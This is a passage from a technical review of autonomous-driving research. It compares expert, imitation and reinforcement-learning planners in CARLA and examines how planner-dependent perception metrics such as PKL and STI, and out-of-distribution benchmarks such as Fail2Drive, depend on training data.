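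The two experts, LEAD and PDM-Lite, had almost the same driving scores. LEAD scored 96.8 and PDM-Lite 97.0 on Bench2Drive, and both scored 73 on Longest6 v2. However, LEAD had a higher success rate on Bench2Drive (96.6% against 92.3%) but completed less of the Longest6 v2 routes (93% against 100%).

Nguyen and colleagues made all the changes to the expert at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. A different expert also changes the student's images as well as the labels, because it approaches junctions at different speeds and stops in different places.

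The changes to the student made most types of infraction less frequent, but they also made the car leave its route more often, because it no longer steered back so strongly towards the target point. That steering had compensated for the student's inability to recover from its own errors.

The finished policy, TransFuser v6, scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2. The expert alone can't account for those scores, because this version also had 73 hours of training data instead of 40, a radar, a wider camera view and a larger image network. The policy's success rate on Bench2Drive was 86.8%, about 10 percentage points below its expert's. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. They adapted a rule-based expert in a simulator, and it is an open question whether the same approach works with human drivers or learned experts.

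### PlanT 2.0: exact positions and the same dependence on data

If students fell short only because they see less, a student given exact positions should drive about as well as its expert. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) comes close to testing this with a privileged agent, also called PlanT 2.0, that learns by imitating PDM-Lite. The agent's inputs are the exact position, size and speed of each relevant object, the route, the speed limit and a simple map of the surrounding roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained every version with three seeds and evaluated each trained policy three times.

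PlanT 2.0 drove CARLA's 20 official validation routes, which are in a simulated town called Town13. The routes average 12.4 kilometres and contain roughly 100 staged events each. The ordinary driving score can fall when an agent gets further along a route, so the test used a normalised driving score, which adjusts the infraction penalty for distance. PlanT 2.0 scored 28.6 ± 2.9, less than half of PDM-Lite's 61.6. Its score fell to 13.4 ± 2.9 when Town13 was left out of its training data.

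Policies that drive from sensor data depend on Town13 in much the same way, as results from Nguyen and colleagues show:

| Policy | Trained with Town13 | Trained without Town13 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (exact positions) | 28.6 | 13.4 | 53% |
| TransFuser++ (sensors) | 4.9 | 2.1 | 57% |
| TransFuser v6 (sensors) | 14.7 | 4.0 | 72% |

Agents given exact positions score much higher in both columns, but PlanT 2.0 still loses about half its score without data from the test town. A failure to recognise objects can't explain this drop, since PlanT 2.0 receives the objects directly.

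The drop has at least two possible causes, the absence of the test town and the reduced variety of the training data. Town13 made up almost 40% of the original data, and Gerstenecker and colleagues repeated the remaining recordings to restore the original size. Removing 40% of the recordings at random would have provided a control for the loss of variety. The score with Town13 may also be inflated, because the policy had probably trained on the same roads it was later tested on. PlanT 2.0's training data are based on those of Zimmerlin and colleagues, who recorded their Town13 data on the validation routes, cut into short pieces.

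Gerstenecker and colleagues investigated what PlanT 2.0 had learned by editing individual scenes and observing how its plan changed. The model's input is a list of objects, which is far easier to edit consistently than camera images.

| Change to the scene | PlanT 2.0's plan | What the training data lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane or to the side of the road | Swerves as if they blocked its lane | Roadworks in other positions |
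| Cones removed from behind the roadworks sign | Ignores the sign | Obstacles that look different |
| Car moved closer to the obstacle | Changes lane too gradually and hits the obstacle | Lane changes of varying steepness |
| Car turned by 10–15 degrees or more, with oncoming traffic | Speeds up to overtake | Overtaking attempts that the expert broke off |
| Car moved to within 6 metres of a parked vehicle that is about to pull out | Drives at 36 km/h | Vehicles that pull out late |

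The overtaking failure comes from the expert's consistency. PDM-Lite starts to turn only when the opposite lane is free, so in the recordings a car at an angle always has a clear road. PlanT 2.0 learned to treat its own angle as a sign that it could go, and stopped accounting for oncoming traffic. Gerstenecker and colleagues had added training examples with a shifted and rotated car, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

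In the parked-vehicle scenario, the policy's own driving creates the unfamiliar situation. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario, so PlanT 2.0 recognises it and brakes before any of them has moved. CARLA times the parked vehicle's departure based on the approaching car's speed, so braking early delays the departure. The approaching car gets closer to the still-parked vehicle than it ever did in training, then accelerates as that vehicle pulls out.

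Passing close to obstacles also leads to collisions when the agent receives their exact positions. The expert, PDM-Lite, leaves very little room, and PlanT 2.0 sometimes grazed obstacles because it returned to its lane slightly too early. Both use the same controller and the expert doesn't have this problem, so the error must lie in the path PlanT 2.0 planned. After a collision, PlanT 2.0 often kept accelerating and hit something else, because the recordings contained only successful driving.

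Two of PlanT 2.0's weaknesses have more to do with its inputs. It receives no information about fences and repeatedly scraped along them on narrow rural roads. It also isn't given its own speed, which Gerstenecker and colleagues left out because early versions that had it showed causal confusion.

The edited scenes show that these failures exist, but not how much each contributes to the gap between PlanT 2.0 and its expert. Gerstenecker and colleagues also didn't retrain the policy on more varied driving to see whether the failures disappeared. Their explanations fit the recordings well, but still need to be tested with an experiment like the one Nguyen and colleagues ran, which held the policy fixed and changed only the expert's driving.

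### Rules, imitation and reward compared

CaRL, the privileged planner by Jaeger and colleagues, learns without any expert. It receives a map-like image of its surroundings and trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r_t = \Delta R_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T_t.$$

Here $\Delta R_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in step $t$. The factors $p_{i,t}$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision or red-light violation ends the drive and sets $T_t = 1$; otherwise $T_t = 0$. The total reward for a drive can't exceed 100, so the policy can't collect endless reward for waiting. An older reward for keeping to an ideal speed led some policies to stay put at green lights, because they could then collect more reward during the next red phase.

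In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) ran CaRL, PlanT 2.0 and PDM-Lite on the same routes. They averaged driving scores over four sets of routes and separately over individual staged events, using the 2.1 scoring rules. The table combines their results with the planners' developers' own.

| Test | PDM-Lite (rules) | PlanT 2.0 (imitation) | CaRL (reward) |
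|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2, driving score | 73 | 74.7 ± 1.1 | 64 ± 2 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 97.0 | 92.4 ± 1.7 | – |
| Bench2Drive, success rate (%) | 92.3 | 83.8 ± 3.3 | – |
| Town13 validation, normalised driving score | 61.6 | 28.6 ± 2.9 | – |
| Whole routes, Atasever and colleagues | 72.0 | 75.1 | 74.4 |
| Single events, Atasever and colleagues | 53.1 | 53.0 | 42.8 |

The three planners have similar scores on whole routes, where a difference of three points may mean little without a measure of how much scores vary between seeds. CaRL had the mildest infraction penalties, with an average factor of 0.87 against 0.76 for PDM-Lite and 0.77 for PlanT 2.0, but it completed only 85% of the distance, compared with 96% and 97%. On left turns at traffic lights, it committed no infractions but covered only 18% of the route, for a score of 18.0.

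PlanT 2.0's strengths and weaknesses differ in part from those of its expert, PDM-Lite. In one type of roadworks event, PlanT 2.0 scored 6.7 and PDM-Lite scored 41.1, which is consistent with PlanT 2.0's trouble with edited roadworks scenes. But when passing a parked obstacle on a two-way road, PlanT 2.0 scored 97.9 and PDM-Lite scored 66.7.

Whether imitation or reward scores higher on Longest6 v2 depends on which imitation planner is compared with CaRL. Jaeger and colleagues trained the original 2022 version of PlanT to imitate PDM-Lite, and it scored two points less than CaRL. PlanT 2.0 scored 13 points more than the original, but its inputs, outputs and training data all differ, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

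Output format alone can change scores substantially. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained nine versions of PlanT 2.0 that differed only in how they represented and generated the planned path. The versions' normalised scores on the Town13 routes ranged from 7.4 to 28.6, a wider gap than leaving out Town13 caused.

CaRL may score lower on single events because it was trained on only the seven scenario types of Longest6 v2, while PlanT 2.0 learned from recordings of the full range. But the two planners also have different inputs, networks and training methods, so Atasever and colleagues treat their results as comparative evidence and don't claim that the training method caused the differences. Training PlanT 2.0 on the same seven types, or CaRL on all of them, would help to separate these explanations.

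Two other large gains have the same problem:

- CaRL's driving score rose from 31 to 64 when its training grew from 10 million to 300 million simulator samples. The number of samples processed together in each update also rose, from 1,024 to 16,384. In an earlier test, raising that number from 256 to 1,024 had lifted the score from 21 to 38, so the extra data may not deserve all the credit.
- TransFuser++ scored 84.2 on Bench2Drive when Zimmerlin and colleagues trained it on PDM-Lite's driving, 20 points above the best earlier policy in their comparison. The earlier policies had learned from a different expert, Think2Drive. Zimmerlin and colleagues believe that the stronger expert explains part of the gain, but the student policies were different too.

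Scores for the same planner also vary between research teams. PDM-Lite, which has no training data or training seed, scored 73 when Jaeger and colleagues tested it on Longest6 v2. It scored 64.0 when Atasever and colleagues tested it on the Longest6 routes, using a different scoring formula and their own conversion of the routes. A nine-point difference between planners tested by different teams could therefore come entirely from how the teams tested them.

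CaRL also has no equivalent of the Town13 experiment, because Jaeger and colleagues trained and tested it in the same towns and did not study how well it drives in new ones. Learning from reward avoids an expert's misleading labels, but the policy still trains on a limited set of roads and events, and its scores so far don't show how much its driving depends on them.

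## Risk metrics that are computed with a learned planner

Engineers can also use learned planners to measure risk. They can estimate how much a particular car matters to safety by deleting it from a trained planner's input and measuring how far the plan changes. The result depends on what the planner has learned, so retraining it can raise or lower the measured risk of an unchanged scene.

### Planner KL divergence

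Engineers usually score an object detector by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many real objects it finds with how many of its detections are correct. Missing a distant parked car lowers this score as much as missing a car that brakes directly ahead. To account for how detection errors affect driving, *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposes running a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and comparing the plans. The resulting metric is called planner KL divergence (PKL).

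For each moment over the next four seconds, their planner gives a probability for every place the car might be. Let $x_{t+\Delta}$ be the car's position $\Delta$ seconds after time $t$, $o^*$ the true objects, $A(s)$ the objects that detector $A$ finds in the sensor readings $s$, and $p_\theta$ the probabilities from a planner with weights $\theta$. Then

$$\text{PKL}(A) = \sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*_{\le t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s_{\le t}))\big),$$

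$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

A perfect detector scores 0, and higher values are worse. To rate a single object, Philion and colleagues deleted it from the list of true objects and used the shortened list in place of the detector's output. The formula assumes that other road users don't react to the car during the four seconds and that the positions at different moments are independent.

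The planner is a neural network trained by behaviour cloning. It receives a bird's-eye map and the outlines of all objects at five moments over the last two seconds. Its training data were 1.2 million trajectories from nuScenes, including the paths of all annotated cars as well as that of the recording vehicle. Training on only the recording vehicle's paths raised the planner's average position error from 1.27 to 1.47 metres. Philion and colleagues do not report how this change affected the PKL values.

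A perfect detector gets a PKL of 0 with any planner. But if a planner ignored other vehicles, every detector would get 0, even one that detected nothing. A low PKL can therefore mean that the detector's errors are harmless or that the planner doesn't respond to them. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) uses PKL to evaluate the quality of trajectory planning, which works only if the planner is already good.

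Philion and colleagues also compared PKL with human judgement. They added artificial errors to real scenes, such as missing objects, slightly shifted objects and one nonexistent object per frame. They then selected 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score, an extended version of mAP, ranked two sets of errors in opposite order. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged which set was more dangerous, and 79% of their 730 answers matched PKL's ranking.

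Some workers may have misunderstood the task. One commented that the car "runs into an object", which suggests the worker confused a detection error with a real collision. The study also used a single trained planner, so it doesn't show whether people would agree with PKL as often after the planner is retrained. Because it collected opinions about danger, it doesn't show whether a high PKL tends to precede a crash.

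### One missed car, two planners

Suppose that a planner at a junction chooses only between waiting and going, and that a detector misses an approaching car. With the car in its input, planner A waits with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2. Without the car it is undecided, at 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19 \text{ nats}.$$

Planner B has the same design but trained on recordings with few approaching cars. It waits with probability 0.55 when the car is there and is also undecided without it:

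$$0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.5} + 0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.5} \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}.$$

The missed car produces a PKL almost 40 times as high with planner A as with planner B, although the junction, the car and the detector's mistake are the same. An engineer who replaced A with B would see PKL fall by 97% and might conclude that the detector had improved.

Retraining can also change PKL by making a planner more confident. Suppose a third planner pulls out with probability 0.5 when the car is there and 0.99 when it isn't, which gives a divergence of 1.61 nats. If retraining raises 0.99 to 0.999, the divergence rises 71% to 2.76 nats, although the planner would almost certainly pull out in the car's absence both before and after retraining. For a planner that is always certain of its action, the divergence is either 0 or infinite. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022)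 avoids KL distances because they assume a degree of randomness in the controller or the data that isn't always there.

A team that updates its detector and retrains its planner at the same time can separate the two effects. Write $K(p,d)$ for the PKL with planner $p$ and detector $d$. Then

$$K(p_{\text{new}},d_{\text{new}}) - K(p_{\text{old}},d_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{K(p_{\text{old}},d_{\text{new}}) - K(p_{\text{old}},d_{\text{old}})}_{\text{new detector}} + \underbrace{K(p_{\text{new}},d_{\text{new}}) - K(p_{\text{old}},d_{\text{new}})}_{\text{new planner}}.$$

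This takes one extra run over the same recorded scenes. It doesn't show which planner gives the better measure of danger, because the old planner may have had gaps that the new data filled.

### The iPrism experiment

Cui, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *iPrism*, ran a hold-out experiment on PKL itself. They generated 4,810 dangerous scenarios in CARLA from crash types described by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and varied details such as the other car's speed and the distance at which it acts. The Learning by Cheating agent (LBC) drove the car. There were five types of scenario, with 1,000 of each except the front accident, which had 810:

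- Ghost cut-in: a car comes up from behind in the next lane and abruptly cuts in.
- Lead cut-in: a car ahead in the next lane cuts in as LBC approaches.
- Lead slowdown: the car in front slows to a stop.
- Front accident: two cars ahead collide with each other.
- Rear-end: a car approaches from behind and hits LBC's car.

Cui and colleagues trained one PKL planner on all five types and another on all except the two kinds of cut-in. For each crash they then measured a warning time, which is the unbroken run of time steps with nonzero risk that lasts until the crash. If the crash happens at step $t_c$ and $r_j$ is the risk at step $j$, the number of warning steps is

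$$\sum_{i=1}^{t_c}\ \prod_{j=i}^{t_c} \mathbf{1}[r_j \neq 0].$$

They compared PKL with time to collision, the distance to the nearest vehicle in the car's path, and their own Safety-Threat Indicator (STI), which measures how many escape routes other vehicles block. The table gives average warning times in seconds, with standard deviations across crashes. It omits front accidents because LBC avoided all of them.

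| Scenario | Time to collision | Distance in path | PKL, trained on all types | PKL, trained without cut-ins | STI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost cut-in | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.30 | 0.14 ± 0.21 | 2.94 ± 0.33 |
| Lead cut-in | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 ± 0.76 | 3.36 ± 4.18 | 8.37 ± 0.70 |
| Lead slowdown | 3.30 ± 0.89 | 5.50 ± 0.89 | 1.22 ± 0.62 | 1.23 ± 0.69 | 2.22 ± 0.23 |
| Rear-end | 0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 1.23 ± 0.11 |
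| Average of the four | 0.83 | 1.38 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 3.69 |

Training the planner without cut-ins shortened its warning for ghost cut-ins from 0.75 to 0.14 seconds but lengthened its warning for lead cut-ins from 1.01 to 3.36 seconds. The average over all types rose from 0.75 to 1.19 seconds, so the planner trained without cut-ins looks like the better warning system on that measure.

Training data also affects how the metrics compare. Cui and colleagues report that STI gives 4.9 times as much warning as PKL, a figure that uses the planner trained on all types. The ratio is 3.1 with the planner trained without cut-ins.

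### Why a longer warning is not always better

The warning time counts every step with nonzero risk, however small. A metric that always returned 0.001 would give the longest possible warning before every crash, but it would be useless because it would give the same warning in safe traffic. A metric computed with an untrained or unreliable planner can come close to this if the plan changes slightly whenever any car appears or disappears.

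Something similar may have happened with the lead cut-ins. A warning time can't be negative, so an average of 3.36 seconds with a standard deviation of 4.18 means the values were very uneven. For example, if 70% of crashes had half a second of warning and 30% had ten seconds, the average would be about 3.4 and the standard deviation about 4.4. Cui and colleagues cite 0.85 to 1.09 seconds as the reaction time needed to prevent an accident, so most warnings in this example would come too late despite the long average.

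The averages also depend on how crashes are weighted. Cui and colleagues gave each of the four scenario types the same weight, but LBC crashed in 519 ghost cut-ins and only 170 lead cut-ins. If every crash counted equally, the averages would be 0.45 seconds with all the training data and 0.51 without cut-ins, and the gain would shrink from 0.44 seconds to about 0.05.

A fairer comparison would give every metric the same rate of false alarms. LBC drove 3,233 of the 4,810 scenarios without a crash. One could set each metric's threshold so that 5% of those safe scenarios exceed it, then measure the warning before crashes. Plots of PKL over time suggest that it would do poorly. Even with the planner trained on all types, PKL was usually higher before crashes than in safe scenarios, but it fluctuated and sometimes fell just before a crash. In some lead cut-ins it was high while the car was in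 no danger.

Two results support the claim that the missing cut-ins caused the change. First, the choice of scenarios can't explain the rise of 2.35 seconds, because the standard error of the 3.36-second average over 170 crashes is only about 0.3 seconds. Second, the warning for lead slowdowns, which both planners had trained on, stayed almost the same (1.22 and 1.23 seconds), so the second planner was not simply worse at everything. Rear-end crashes add little evidence because their warning was already close to zero.

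But Cui and colleagues don't describe repeated trainings, and a new seed alone might have changed the result, as with driving policies. They also had no control in which the same amount of data was removed at random. If the planner trained on the scenarios in equal proportion, leaving out cut-ins removed about 42% of the data. They don't describe separate test scenarios for PKL either, so the planner trained on all types may have been tested on cut-ins from its own training data. Given this experiment, PKL probably depends strongly on the planner's training data, but the figures come from one comparison and can't be used to predict how much another planner's PKL would change.

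PKL gave only 0.01 seconds of warning before rear-end crashes, even when the planner had trained on them. A likely reason is that a car approaching from behind often doesn't change where the car in front should go. PKL measures influence on the plan, so it misses dangers that don't change the plan. More training data would not fix this unless the recordings showed drivers getting out of the way.

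### Escape routes instead of a planner

The STI metric works without a learned planner. It starts from the car's current position and speed, tries different combinations of acceleration and steering in a simple motion model, and discards every path that hits another vehicle or leaves the road. The remaining paths are the escape routes. Let $|T|$ be the space they cover, $|T^{/i}|$ the space if vehicle $i$ were not there, and $|T^{\varnothing}|$ the space on an empty road. Then

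$$\text{STI}^{(i)} = \frac{|T^{/i}| - |T|}{|T^{\varnothing}|}, \qquad \text{STI}^{\text{combined}} = \frac{|T^{\varnothing}| - |T|}{|T^{\varnothing}|}.$$

Suppose the escape routes cover 100 units on an empty road and 40 in the actual traffic, and removing one car would raise this to 70. That car's STI is (70 − 40)/100 = 0.30, and the combined STI of all vehicles is (100 − 40)/100 = 0.60. If two vehicles block the same escape route, removing either one leaves it blocked, so neither vehicle's STI includes the lost route, and only the combined value reflects the danger. PKL has the same weakness when engineers delete one object at a time.

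STI has no trained weights, so retraining can't change the score it gives a scene. Its warning times in the table are not directly comparable with PKL's, because Cui and colleagues calculated STI's times from the true future paths of the other vehicles, whereas the PKL planner predicts from what has already happened. For example, if a car is going to cut in two seconds from now, its true path already blocks escape routes in the STI calculation before the car starts to turn, but no vehicle on the road would have that information.

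STI also benefits from counting any nonzero value as a warning. In Argoverse, a dataset of ordinary recorded driving, the median combined STI was 0.09, so an alarm that went off at any nonzero value would sound at least half the time in normal traffic.

A second experiment gives better evidence for STI because it used predicted paths and counted crashes. Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller that overrides LBC by braking or accelerating, with a reward that favoured a low STI. To calculate the reward, they assumed that other vehicles would keep the same speed and turn rate. The controller prevented 49% of LBC's crashes in ghost cut-ins, 98% in lead cut-ins and 87% in lead slowdowns. When they removed STI from the reward, the figures were 1%, 2% and 86%.

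STI clearly helped with cut-ins, but the controller is itself a learned policy. It was trained on one scenario of each type, the one with the highest average STI before the crash, and tested on variations of the same types, so the results don't show how it would handle other kinds of danger. The reported collision rate is the number of LBC's original crashes minus those avoided, so it leaves out any new crashes the controller caused in scenarios LBC had driven safely.

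### What the two agents' crashes can and cannot show

Cui and colleagues also ran a second agent, Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), which compares plans using several imitation-learned models and prefers those that score well even in the most pessimistic model. Its designers intended it for unfamiliar situations. These are the numbers of collisions in 1,000 scenarios of each type:

| Scenario | LBC | RIP |
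|---|---|---|
| Ghost cut-in | 519 | 478 |
| Lead cut-in | 170 | 671 |
| Lead slowdown | 118 | 440 |

RIP crashed almost four times as often as LBC in both lead cut-ins and lead slowdowns, but slightly less often in ghost cut-ins. The difference of 41 ghost cut-in crashes could be due to chance. If the two sets of results were independent, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time between equally good agents. A paired test would be more informative, but it would require both agents' outcomes for each scenario.

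The table doesn't isolate the effect of training data. Cui and colleagues argue that such scenarios are out of distribution for both agents, but that can't by itself explain why one crashed so much more than the other. The agents also differ in their networks, in how they choose a plan and in the demonstrations they learned from. Cui and colleagues used the weights that LBC's developers had published. RIP's weights were not available, so they trained it themselves with the published code and data, and a less successful training run could account for part of the difference in crashes.

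They suggest that RIP would probably crash less if it trained on their scenarios. To test this, they would need to retrain RIP with and without cut-ins in the training data and keep everything else the same, as they did with the PKL planner. Until then, the collision counts show that both agents are unsafe in these scenarios, but not how much of the problem comes from the training data.

### A changed plan is not the same as a dangerous one

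Even a planner with ideal training data can give a misleading PKL, because the size of a change in the plan is a poor measure of how much harm the change does. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives an example with traffic cones. A wrongly detected cone may make the car take a long but harmless detour, while another error makes it swerve slightly and hit a cone. The detour can get the worse PKL score because it changes the path more.

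One risk metric measures how a perception error changes the planner's preferences between actions. It applies to planners that give each action $a$ a utility $U(s,a)$ in each state of the world $s$ and choose the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a car can keep going, which has a utility of −10 if a cone is in its path and 0 otherwise, or brake hard, which always has a utility of −5. If the cone is off to the side but the detector places it in the car's path, braking appears better by 5 when keeping going is actually better by 5.

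Li and Yang split the detector's error into a part that changes the comparison between the two actions and a part that doesn't. In this example, the first part accounts for a third of the squared error. The split separates out errors that look large but don't affect the decision. It can also register errors that PKL may miss because they leave the chosen path unchanged, such as two phantom cones, one close to each side of the path.

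This measure depends on training data only if the planner's utility function is learned. In that case, a planner that never encountered cut-ins in training may assign them the wrong cost, and the measure will be wrong for cut-ins too. Retraining can't change a utility function that the designers wrote by hand, though they may have set its costs badly.

Other studies have found cases where PKL is hard to interpret. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) calculated PKL for all detectors submitted to the nuScenes competition. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 overall but only 0.47 among the best detectors. A team choosing between good detectors might therefore pick a different one depending on the metric.

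The median PKL of MEGVII, one of the leading detectors, was better at night (0.30) than overall (0.77), although its mAP was worse (0.37 at night and 0.53 overall). Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer people and vehicles around. If so, the better PKL doesn't mean the detector works better in the dark. They also note that the planner doesn't receive the route as an input, so it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at a junction.

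Guo and colleagues also surrounded the car with phantom vehicles. At a distance of three metres, 10 phantoms gave a PKL of 217 and 30 phantoms gave 179. They think the planner may plan a path through modest congestion but no forward movement in extreme congestion. Thirty cars can't fit on a circle of that size, so the planner can't have learned from any such scene. Its output there, and therefore the PKL, depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

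Guo and colleagues mostly report medians, which limit the influence of outliers on comparisons between detectors. But the outliers may be what matters for a safety decision. A detector could miss a pedestrian directly ahead in one scene out of a thousand without visibly changing the median.

### Measures without a learned planner

The Object Criticality Model uses fixed formulas to rate each object by its distance, time to collision and whether it is on a collision course. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared it with PKL on nuScenes. Across 894 scenes with a real detector's errors, the rank correlation between the two metrics was only 0.32. It rose to 0.60 when they deleted nearby objects from scenes with at most four cars.

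In one scene, the car turns right at a junction while two other cars pass in front of it. When Rønnestad and colleagues deleted the nearer one from the detections, PKL improved slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31. The planner-free recall score, which weights each object by its criticality, fell from 0.998 to 0.720. The drop in recall is the more sensible result here. PKL may have improved because the missing detection offset the effect of another detection error on the plan. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both metrics. Their recordings contain no crashes caused by these errors, so the comparison can't establish which metric predicts crashes better.

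Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units. For an object that the detector misses, they calculate the hardest braking the car would need to avoid it. If the object moves at constant speed, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,t_r)},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $R$ the distance and $t_r$ the reaction time. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, needs 1.9 m/s² from 30 metres away but 7.1 m/s² from 10 metres. For phantoms they add up the speed that the car would lose by braking for no reason. In one recording, a phantom that lasted 19 seconds would have cost 7.2 m/s.

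By these measures, 65 to 93% of detection errors on two datasets fell below the thresholds for a critical error, so counting all errors equally would greatly overstate the risk. But the method also rates many harmless errors as critical, because its first step checks only whether a collision is physically possible and ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the self-driving car's path. A stricter check discards nearly all errors, perhaps including some dangerous ones. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding errors worth inspecting, not for certifying that a system is safe.

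Metrics like these still require judgement, because someone has to choose the thresholds, the motion model and the weight given to distance. These choices are written down and stay the same until someone changes them, whereas a new batch of recordings can change a learned planner's assessments without anyone intending it.

### Planners that direct the detector

Planner-based measures are starting to be used in the vehicle as well as in evaluation. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) place hypothetical objects at many points around the car and check which would change the planner's action. Their system then uses high resolution only for the image regions where an unseen object would change the action and for the detections on which the current action depends. On three datasets, it chose the same action as full high-resolution processing in about 98% of frames,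 using about a quarter of the pixels.

They prove that the action is always the same for certain kinds of planner, such as a braking controller that responds to the most urgent object, if detection works equally well on image sections and the sections cover every relevant location. Real images meet these conditions only approximately, and the proof doesn't establish that the action is safe. If engineers used the method with a learned planner like B, which hardly responds to approaching cars, the system might not look closely at the places where such cars appear. The vehicle could then fail to detect them because of a gap in the planner's training data.

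### Letting the errors play out

A metric's dependence on the planner is partly desirable for a team that wants to know how detection errors affect its own vehicle, since the same missed car may be harmless with one planner and fatal with another. The dependence becomes a problem when the metric and the vehicle use different planners, or when the team retrains only one of them. Closed-loop tests with the vehicle's own planner avoid this mismatch and count collisions directly, but running a full detector on simulated sensor data is slow.

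Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, replaced the detector in CARLA with a small network that reproduces its errors. The network receives facts such as an object's position, speed and how much of it is hidden, and predicts whether the detector would find the object and where the detector would place it. This cut computing time by a factor of 20. Because the network handles one real object at a time, it can't produce phantoms, the kind of error PKL was most sensitive to in the tests by Rønnestad and colleagues. The network learns the detector's errors from examples, so it may reproduce them poorly in situations the examples don't cover.

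## Choosing tests that reveal gaps in the training data

Benchmark scenes usually resemble the training recordings. In CARLA, both contain the same staged events with the same few models of car, cone and pedestrian, so a policy can pass a test by recognising an event it was trained on. If a situation is missing from the training data, it is probably missing from the test too, so the score won't reveal the gap.

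### Changing one thing in a familiar scene

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short CARLA routes to get around this problem. In each pair, one route contains a standard event, and the other keeps the location and traffic but changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changes fall into 17 classes, and the rules forbid training on any of them.

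Seven learned policies each drove the routes with three evaluation seeds. Success rates were on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones, while driving scores were only 8.6% lower. PlanT 2.0, which receives exact positions, had the largest drop in success rate, from 85% to 58%. A rule-based expert's success rate fell from 97% to 95%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios, so its result shows only that the routes can be driven.

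The drop depended heavily on the kind of change. These are averages for the four strongest policies, using the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate:

| What the changed route requires | Example | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Stopping because the whole road is blocked | 53.6% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | Roadworks without the usual sign or cones | 33.6% |
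| Slowing down for an unfamiliar reason | An animal instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Ignoring something harmless | Roadworks in the next lane | Small |

When the cones were removed from roadworks and only the large warning sign remained, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. The model had also failed to react to the sign when its developers edited single scenes.

The six or so pairs per class are too few to compare an old and a retrained policy class by class. With 17 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of camera-based driving, guards against this with Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. It also uses 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar drives per configuration, with the same routes and seeds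 for every policy.

Under Holm's correction, the smallest of 17 p-values must be below 0.05/17, or about 0.003, to be significant. If a retrained policy newly failed all six routes of one class, McNemar's test would give p = 0.03, which is too high. Reaching the threshold would take ten new failures and no new passes. A team that suspects a particular gap should therefore name it before testing and write at least ten variants of a scenario that tests it. If the policy's recordings contain few cut-ins, the team could start with the staged cut-ins from iPrism.

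A failure is evidence of a gap in the training data only if a safe response was possible. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) calculate in advance whether one is, based on how quickly the cars can brake and accelerate. Suppose the tested car needs 4 seconds to clear a junction and the speed limit on the crossing road is 15 m/s. It can cross safely if the nearest approaching car is at least 60 metres away. The test puts that car at the shortest safe distance and starts the tested car where it still has just enough room to stop, so both waiting and crossing are safe but neither leaves much margin. The four policies' results differed significantly from their evaluations on the CARLA Leaderboard.

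### How well open-loop results predict closed-loop driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that the two kinds of test could give opposite rankings. It compared planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenes. One was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that follows the lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Another, PDM-Open, was a small network that received the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, but nothing about other road users.

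| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

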